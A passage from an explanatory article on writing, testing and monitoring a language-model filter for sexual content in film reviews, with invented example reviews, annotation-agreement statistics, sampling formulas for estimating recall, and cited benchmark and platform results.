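| Model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
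| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

On a separate test with a sexual category, CaseLaw had 91.0% precision and 92.3% recall. The best rival scores were 88.1% and 87.0%. That test used prompts and harmless rewrites of them, so it's weak evidence about reviews.

CaseLaw handled the policy change well because people had updated the labels in its library. If the library changed at the same rate as the whole dataset, that update took about 8,000 new labels. The written-rule result also depends on how well the researchers drafted their prompt. In the Bluesky study, the best model had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples of typical past decisions. The examples made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower.

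Majumdar and colleagues also found that the most similar past posts made poor examples, because they led models to flag too much. This seems to conflict with CaseLaw's results, possibly because their prompts had ten examples for each harmful label and only ten safe posts in total, while CaseLaw's library had equal numbers for each label. Making the largest group in that library eight times the size of the smallest lowered average F1 from 83.8% to 69.3%.

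The developers trained the extraction model on 100,000 annotated posts, and 20 expert moderators labelled the cases over five rounds, with blind checks on a tenth of the labels. With only 1,000 cases in the library, average F1 was 64.0%. Few review sites could afford this much initial work, and a site would also struggle to collect enough rare positive cases to keep the library balanced.

Small policy changes can also be harder with a case library. A site with a written rule can stop counting remarks about looks by deleting a clause, but a site with a case library has to find every case that depended on such a remark, and a keyword search for "handsome" would miss most of them. For a small site, precedents are more useful as a file of past decisions from which editors choose examples for a written rule.

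### A worked draft in three versions

The draft below turns Back Row's scope statement into an instruction. The narrow version is for the reviews that readers see only after a click, and the middle version is for the under-13 view. The broad version is for an imagined schools edition. All three share this text:

> INSTRUCTION. Judge the title and text of one film review. Ignore anything you know about the film. Answer with one character and nothing else: 1, 0 or ?.
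>
> DEFINITIONS. "Detail" means saying how people touch each other during sex, or describing genitals or physical arousal, in plain words or in code. A single phrase with a double meaning is a joke, not detail. A joke is "crude" if it points to a particular sexual act, to genitals or to arousal. It is "mild" if it points only to attraction or to the fact that people have slept together. A "sexual wish" says that the writer would like sexual contact with a real person or a character.
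>
> CRITERIA. [Insert the narrow, middle or broad criteria.]
>
> PRIORITY. Treat a quoted line as the writer's own. Apply the same standard whatever people's sex or gender. Plain terms for health, birth or sex education never count, but this exemption doesn't cover the rest of the review. If one passage calls for 1 and another for 0, answer 1. If the answer depends on whether a phrase has a sexual meaning, and the text doesn't settle it, answer ?.
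>
> Answer with one character: 1, 0 or ?.
>
> EXAMPLES. [Insert the six examples with this version's answers.]

The criteria are:

| Version | Answer 1 if the review contains | Answer 0 if it contains only |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Detail | Sex or nudity without detail, jokes, sexual wishes, remarks about looks |
| Middle | Detail, a crude joke, a sexual wish, or an account of what happens in a sex scene | A mention that sex or nudity occurs, including when and for how long; mild jokes; remarks about looks |
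| Broad | Any mention of sex or nudity, any sexual joke, a sexual wish, or a remark on how attractive someone's body or face is | Kissing, romance, marriage, the film's certificate |

The examples have these answers:

| Example in the prompt | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They kiss through most of the second act." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "There's one short sex scene near the end." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
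| "He's the best-looking man ever to hold a trumpet." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "He can practise his scales on me any night." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The sex scene starts in the shower and ends in the neighbours' hedge." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "She puts her hand down his trousers, and the camera goes with it." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Applying the three versions by hand to eight other invented reviews gives these answers:

| Review | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
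|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Rated 18, and the dog steals every scene." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. "A film about a midwife, with a birth shown in full. Bring tissues." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. "Two nude swims, both in the first hour." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. "The violinist's cheekbones deserve their own credit." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. "The plumber was very thorough, if you ask the widow." | 0 | 0 | ? |
| 6. "'I'll polish your cutlass,' says the bosun. My grandmother writes better jokes." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
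| 7. "The sex scene goes on for ten minutes and costs them a bed, a lamp and his wrist." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. "Her hand is under the baker's apron for a full minute, and she isn't looking for a spoon." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The narrow version of the instruction flags one review, the middle version flags three, and the broad version flags five and sends a sixth to an editor. The sixth review leaves unclear whether a plumber slept with a widow or only fixed her sink. This matters only under the broad version, because the other two allow a mild joke. A broad rule therefore creates more work for editors as well as more flags.

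The scope statement puts crude jokes at level 2 and sexual detail "in code" at level 3, but the bosun's line, "I'll polish your cutlass", fits both descriptions. Without the sentence about double meanings, two careful readers could give different answers under the narrow version.

The review with the baker's apron is still borderline under the narrow version, because the reviewer never says what the hand is doing. The editors could settle it by adding the review to the examples with the answer they want. They would then need a new review to test the same point, because the model could copy the answer from its prompt without applying the definition.

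## Testing the rule and deciding what people review

The answers to the eight sample reviews came from applying Back Row's rule by hand. To test the instruction properly, the editors need a few hundred real reviews, labelled by hand in the same way, that they didn't use to write the rule. The quality of these reference labels depends on what the editors ask the labellers to do.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

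An editor could ask a colleague whether "The violinist's cheekbones deserve their own credit" meets the criteria in the middle version of the rule. The correct answer is no, whatever the colleague thinks of the remark. If the editor instead asks whether the colleague considers the remark adult content, any honest answer is correct.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive labelling, which follows a written rule, from descriptive labelling, which follows personal opinion. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

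| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters a lot for rare content. Two editors who each flagged a random 2% of reviews would agree on about 96% of them, but their kappa would be about 0.

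People with only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. So if Back Row gives its labellers a one-line definition of adult content, it will probably collect opinions, even if everyone believes they are applying a rule. The experiment covered only hate speech, but Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which people in eight countries also differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is.

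When two people apply the same rule and disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the editors can fix either problem. If the two were giving their own opinions instead, they may simply have different views, and a majority vote would hide the difference.

To find out whether the model follows the instruction, Back Row needs labels based on the rule. Opinions help the site decide whether it has the right rule. If many parents object to the remark about cheekbones, the editors might change the criteria, but the model was still right to pass the review under the old ones. Large platforms generally want the rule applied. According to *CoPE*, they mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, and their policies often specify when to refer a case to someone more senior.

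*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site tests its labellers, with adult content as the example. Specialists label a small, expensive "golden set", and Pinterest scores all other labellers, both people and models, against it. Low agreement between labellers, measured by kappa, triggers a review of the policy and the training. If the labellers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they are all making the same mistake. At Back Row, for example, three freelancers might all pass quoted innuendo because none of them noticed the sentence about quotations.

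### When the rule supports two answers

Some reviews remain borderline even after the editors have discussed them. The narrow version of the rule allows either answer for the review about the hand under the baker's apron, but if the reference label is 1 and the model answers 0, an ordinary score still counts that as a miss.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried to measure how often this happens on Reddit, where they both work. They gave a second model the content, the rules, past decisions and the first model's decision, and asked whether the rules could justify that decision. When the first model was counted as missing content that human moderators had removed, its decision was defensible under the written rules about 80% of the time. In about 6% of cases, the model and the moderators agreed on a decision that the rules didn't support.

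The 80% figure probably overstates the model's performance. The second model can justify leaving content up by finding no rule against it, but it needs a rule that applies to justify a removal. When O'Herlihy and Català tested their checks with deliberately unsound justifications, all 39 that escaped detection were for leaving up content that moderators had removed. People checked only 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with the system's at 0.66. Reddit hadn't used the system for live decisions.

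O'Herlihy and Català also contrast an F1 of 45.7% with a defensible share of 92.3%. The gap means little, because only the defensible share counts correct decisions to leave content up.

Their experiment on rule text is more useful. The second model checked the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community, against three versions of the community's rules. With only the rules' headings, the opposite decision would also have been defensible in 18.2% of cases. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text, with exceptions and worked examples, reduced it to 7.4%. For removals alone, the share fell from 32.0% to 10.2% with the short descriptions and examples, and the full text didn't reduce it further. Röttger and colleagues' short definition hadn't helped their labellers, perhaps because it came without examples.

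A small site can manage without a second model by allowing a third reference label, "either", for borderline reviews. Suppose Back Row has 200 test reviews, and the editors mark 20 of them "either". The model matches 171 of the other 180, or 95%. If the editors had labeled those 20 yes or no and the model had matched half of them, its score would have been 90.5%. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) similarly splits its test items into those on which annotators agreed and those on which they didn't. The site should publish the number of "either" labels next to the score, since editors could raise the score by calling hard cases borderline.

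### Looking for misses among unflagged reviews

In the earlier example of 10,000 reviews, the broad rule flagged 463, 169 of them correctly. An editor can measure precision by reading the flagged reviews. To measure recall, the editor also has to find out how many of the 9,537 unflagged reviews should have been flagged. There are 31, but the editor wouldn't know that without checking the unflagged reviews.

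A random check of 500 unflagged reviews would find 1.6 of the 31 on average. About one time in five it would find none, and the estimated recall would be 100% instead of the true 84.5%. If it found one, the estimate would be 90%, and if it found four, 69%.

It's better to check more heavily where misses are likely and then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 537 of the unflagged reviews scored just below the threshold and contain 24 of the misses, while the other 9,000 contain 7. The editors read 150 from the first group and 350 from the second. Each miss they find stands for the number of reviews in its group divided by the number they read there:

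estimated misses = (537 / 150) × m₁ + (9,000 / 350) × m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the misses found in the two groups. If the editors find 7 near the threshold and none elsewhere, they estimate 25 misses and a recall of 87%. One more miss in the large group would add almost 26 to the estimate and lower recall to 77%.

That sensitivity limits how far the editors should concentrate their reading. The table compares three ways to read 500 reviews.

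| Reviews read | Misses found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 1.6 | 24 |
| 150 near the threshold, 350 others | 7.0 | 15 |
| 400 near the threshold, 100 others | 18.0 | 25 |

Reading 400 near the threshold finds the most misses, so it's the best choice for an editor who wants examples for improving the rule. But it gives the worst estimate of recall, because a single miss found among the other 100 would count as 90 misses.

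Pinterest samples in this way every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set each item's chance of selection in proportion to

views × (risk score^γ + ε)

and then divide by that chance when they compute the result. The small constant ε keeps every item selectable, and γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items. Using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the range was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

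Other tests show similar gains. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared 600 random checks with 60 checks from each of ten groups, on a task with very uneven classes. Over 1,000 repetitions, sampling by group cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined groups with score-based sampling inside each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, their average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On another set of digits, score-based sampling without groups did better. They tested tables and images, not text, so a review site should expect a gain but not one of a particular size.

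Editors won't find every missed review by checking the model's scores, because a review containing an innuendo the model doesn't recognise may score close to zero. Editors can also search for unflagged reviews that resemble known positive cases. Majumdar and colleagues chose some of their Bluesky posts this way and found far more unsafe ones than in a random sample, although Bluesky's own system hadn't labelled any of them.

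The same checks can correct a site's estimate of how much adult content it receives. If q is the share of reviews flagged, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

prevalence = (q − F) / (R − F)

For the broad rule, this gives (0.0463 − 0.03) / (0.845 − 0.03), or 2%. If the site had measured F as 0.025 instead of 0.03, the estimate would have been 2.6%. When positive cases are rare, small errors in the false positive rate change the estimate much more than small errors in recall.

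### Comparing two wordings on the same reviews

Suppose the old wording flags 40 of 1,000 reviews and a new one flags 42. The new wording may have dropped 15 of the old flags and added 17 others, even though the total rose by only two. The editors should count the changes in each direction and read those 32 reviews without knowing which wording flagged each one.

If the new wording is right on 20 of the 32 reviews whose label changed and the old one is right on 12, the evidence that the new wording is better is still weak. Tossing a fair coin 32 times gives a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. With 64 changed reviews and the same proportions, the chance falls to about 6%.

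Some label changes may come from the new clause's phrasing rather than its meaning. To estimate how many, the site can run the old wording twice, then run a paraphrase of it. If the paraphrase changes 25 labels and the new clause changes 32, most of those 32 changes may come from phrasing. If the paraphrase changes only 4, the clause's meaning is probably the main cause.

Another test needs no reference labels. Back Row's broad version covers everything in its narrow version, so every review flagged under the narrow version should also be flagged under the broad one. If 6 of the narrow version's 80 flags are missing under the broad version, the model has made at least one mistake on each of those 6 reviews. Answers of "?" need a separate count. A model that flagged everything would pass, so the test can reveal errors but can't show that the filter is good.

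Tian and colleagues compared prompts for the same models on Pinterest's adult-content set. The figures are percentage-point differences from a single non-specialist reviewer.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt to limit false positives | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
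| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt to limit false positives | −19.0 | +19.5 | +43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Changing the prompt moved GPT-5's recall by almost 24 points but Gemini's by only 3. Tian and colleagues don't print the prompts, so the wording may also have differed between models. Still, a site that changes models should compare wordings again instead of assuming that the same one will still work best.

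For the last comparison, Back Row would swap the answers, telling the model to answer 0 for a positive case and 1 for a review that passes, and would change the six examples to match. The same reviews should still be flagged.

### Safety-Flag's results

Hu included both a paraphrase and a swap in Safety-Flag, the benchmark released in September 2026. It takes about 200 items from each of seven public test collections, and roughly half of the items are harmful. The collections include everyday moral judgments, offensive dialogue, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows average error rates for some of the models. The two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, were not tested on the moral judgments.

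| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

The wording test covered four of the models on three collections. On the moral judgments, Gemma-2-9B at first flagged 26% of the harmless items and missed 6% of the harmful ones. After Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", under the same policy, the model flagged 4% of the harmless items and missed 46% of the harmful ones.

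Paraphrasing the instruction had little effect on Gemma there. On the harmless requests that sound dangerous, however, a paraphrase cut Llama's false alarm rate from 97% to 49%. Llama still erred mainly by flagging too much, but a site's readers would notice the difference.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing the gap between the two raw answer numbers, here called y and n as before, by a constant T:

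corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y − n) / T))

The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. For Gemma, T was about 6, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.68. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It doesn't change the order of the reviews or any flag at a threshold of 0.5. Since Hu fitted T on items that were half harmful, a site with few positive cases would have to fit its own value.

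Most of these models are small and older, and none of the collections consists of reviews, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a current large model would perform on a film site. They're more relevant to a site that wants to use a cheap model to read everything.

### Which reviews go to a person

A site can have people decide the cases where the model is least confident. In Safety-Flag, handing people the least confident half of the items cut Gemma's error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was confident about many of its mistakes. Few sites could have people read half their reviews, and handing over a fifth cut Gemma's error rate only to 12.6%.

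For all six general-purpose models, the probability of the answer was a better guide to likely mistakes than a confidence rating from 1 to 10 written by the model. O'Herlihy and Català found ordinary output confidence of little use for finding mistakes, because it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even on contested decisions.

O'Herlihy and Català propose deciding what people review rule by rule instead of item by item. A community would get automatic decisions only if at least 90% of its past decisions were defensible and no more than 15% were ambiguous. That would cover 78.6% of decisions and cut the share of indefensible ones from 5.66% to 2.72%. They call this a 64.9% reduction, although those two rates give 52%. People would make the decisions for the other communities. Back Row could apply the idea to its clauses, automating the one on descriptions of genitals and sending sexual wishes to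 an editor if the staff often disagree about them.

Suppose Back Row receives 500 reviews a day, so the broad version flags about 23, and an editor has time to read 40. The editor could read every flagged review and every "?", then spend most of the remaining time on unflagged reviews near the threshold. I would still reserve about five of the 40 for reviews picked at random from the other unflagged ones. Most will be harmless, but reading them gives the site a chance to find innuendo that the model scores near zero.

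### Yelp's system in use

Yelp has run a filter with human review on live traffic for several years. Its model is fine-tuned rather than prompted, so it receives no written rule. Yelp had plenty of training material, including over 26,500 reported reviews it removed in 2022 for threats, lewdness or hate speech.

Many of the old reviews weren't labelled by type of offence. The engineers asked language models to sort them by type, giving the models a few examples or none, and then rebalanced the training set. Prompting helped to prepare the data, although the final filter doesn't use prompting.

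After the tests on simulated traffic, the engineers chose a threshold that kept precision high. Moderators decide on each flagged review. In 2023, this process stopped more than 23,600 reviews before publication.

Yelp (2025) reports that in 2024 its moderators removed over 24,500 reviews in the United States after language models flagged them. That was about half of the roughly 47,900 reviews removed there for inappropriate content. Yelp gives no separate count of model-flagged removals for 2025.

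These figures don't give the filter's precision or recall, because Yelp doesn't publish how many flags the moderators rejected and nobody knows how many inappropriate reviews stayed up. The half that the models didn't flag in 2024 isn't a reliable count of misses, because it may include content the models weren't meant to detect and reviews that moderators found first in another way.

Yelp retrains the model on its moderators' decisions and expects recall to improve. Moderators' decisions on flagged reviews mainly help correct false alarms. Reducing misses requires training on reviews that the model passed but someone else caught. The reports that Yelp still collects from users and businesses are valuable training data because they can identify those reviews.

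### When to test again

The site should rerun its test set before switching to a new model version, because GPT-3.5's recall on Reddit comments fell sharply between two versions with the same prompt. Dobi and colleagues check every model update against specialists' labels and keep to a fixed model version where the provider allows it. They also store the versions of the model, prompt and policy with each day's results. Without this record, a site that notices a change in its flags can't tell which of the three caused it.

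When a site edits its policy, the test labels have to change before the prompt does. At Pinterest, specialists first relabel the golden set under the new policy, which shows how many items the edit affects. They then test models against the new labels. If Back Row starts to count remarks about faces and 9 of its 400 test reviews change from 0 to 1, the new instruction should change the model's labels on those 9 and very few others. This comparison also tests the model's steerability on the site's own material.

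**New slang.** An old test set doesn't contain new slang, so it can't show whether the model misses it. Pinterest therefore scores its models separately on the newest items in the golden set. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool for expanding the test set as the prompt develops. When the model gets a comment wrong, the tool helps the user find similar comments and generate new ones. If Back Row's model misses a new euphemism, the editors could collect ten more uses of it, including a few innocent ones. They should use some to revise the rule and keep the rest for testing.

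Pinterest also reruns the same model and prompt on the same items from time to time. If the results differ, the cause is probably a software fault or randomness in the model. A sudden rise in flags on live traffic is harder to interpret, since it could come from the filter or from the reviews themselves, for example when a new erotic thriller becomes popular. Before accepting such a rise as real, Dobi and colleagues label the same items again and send the ones that most affect the total to specialists.
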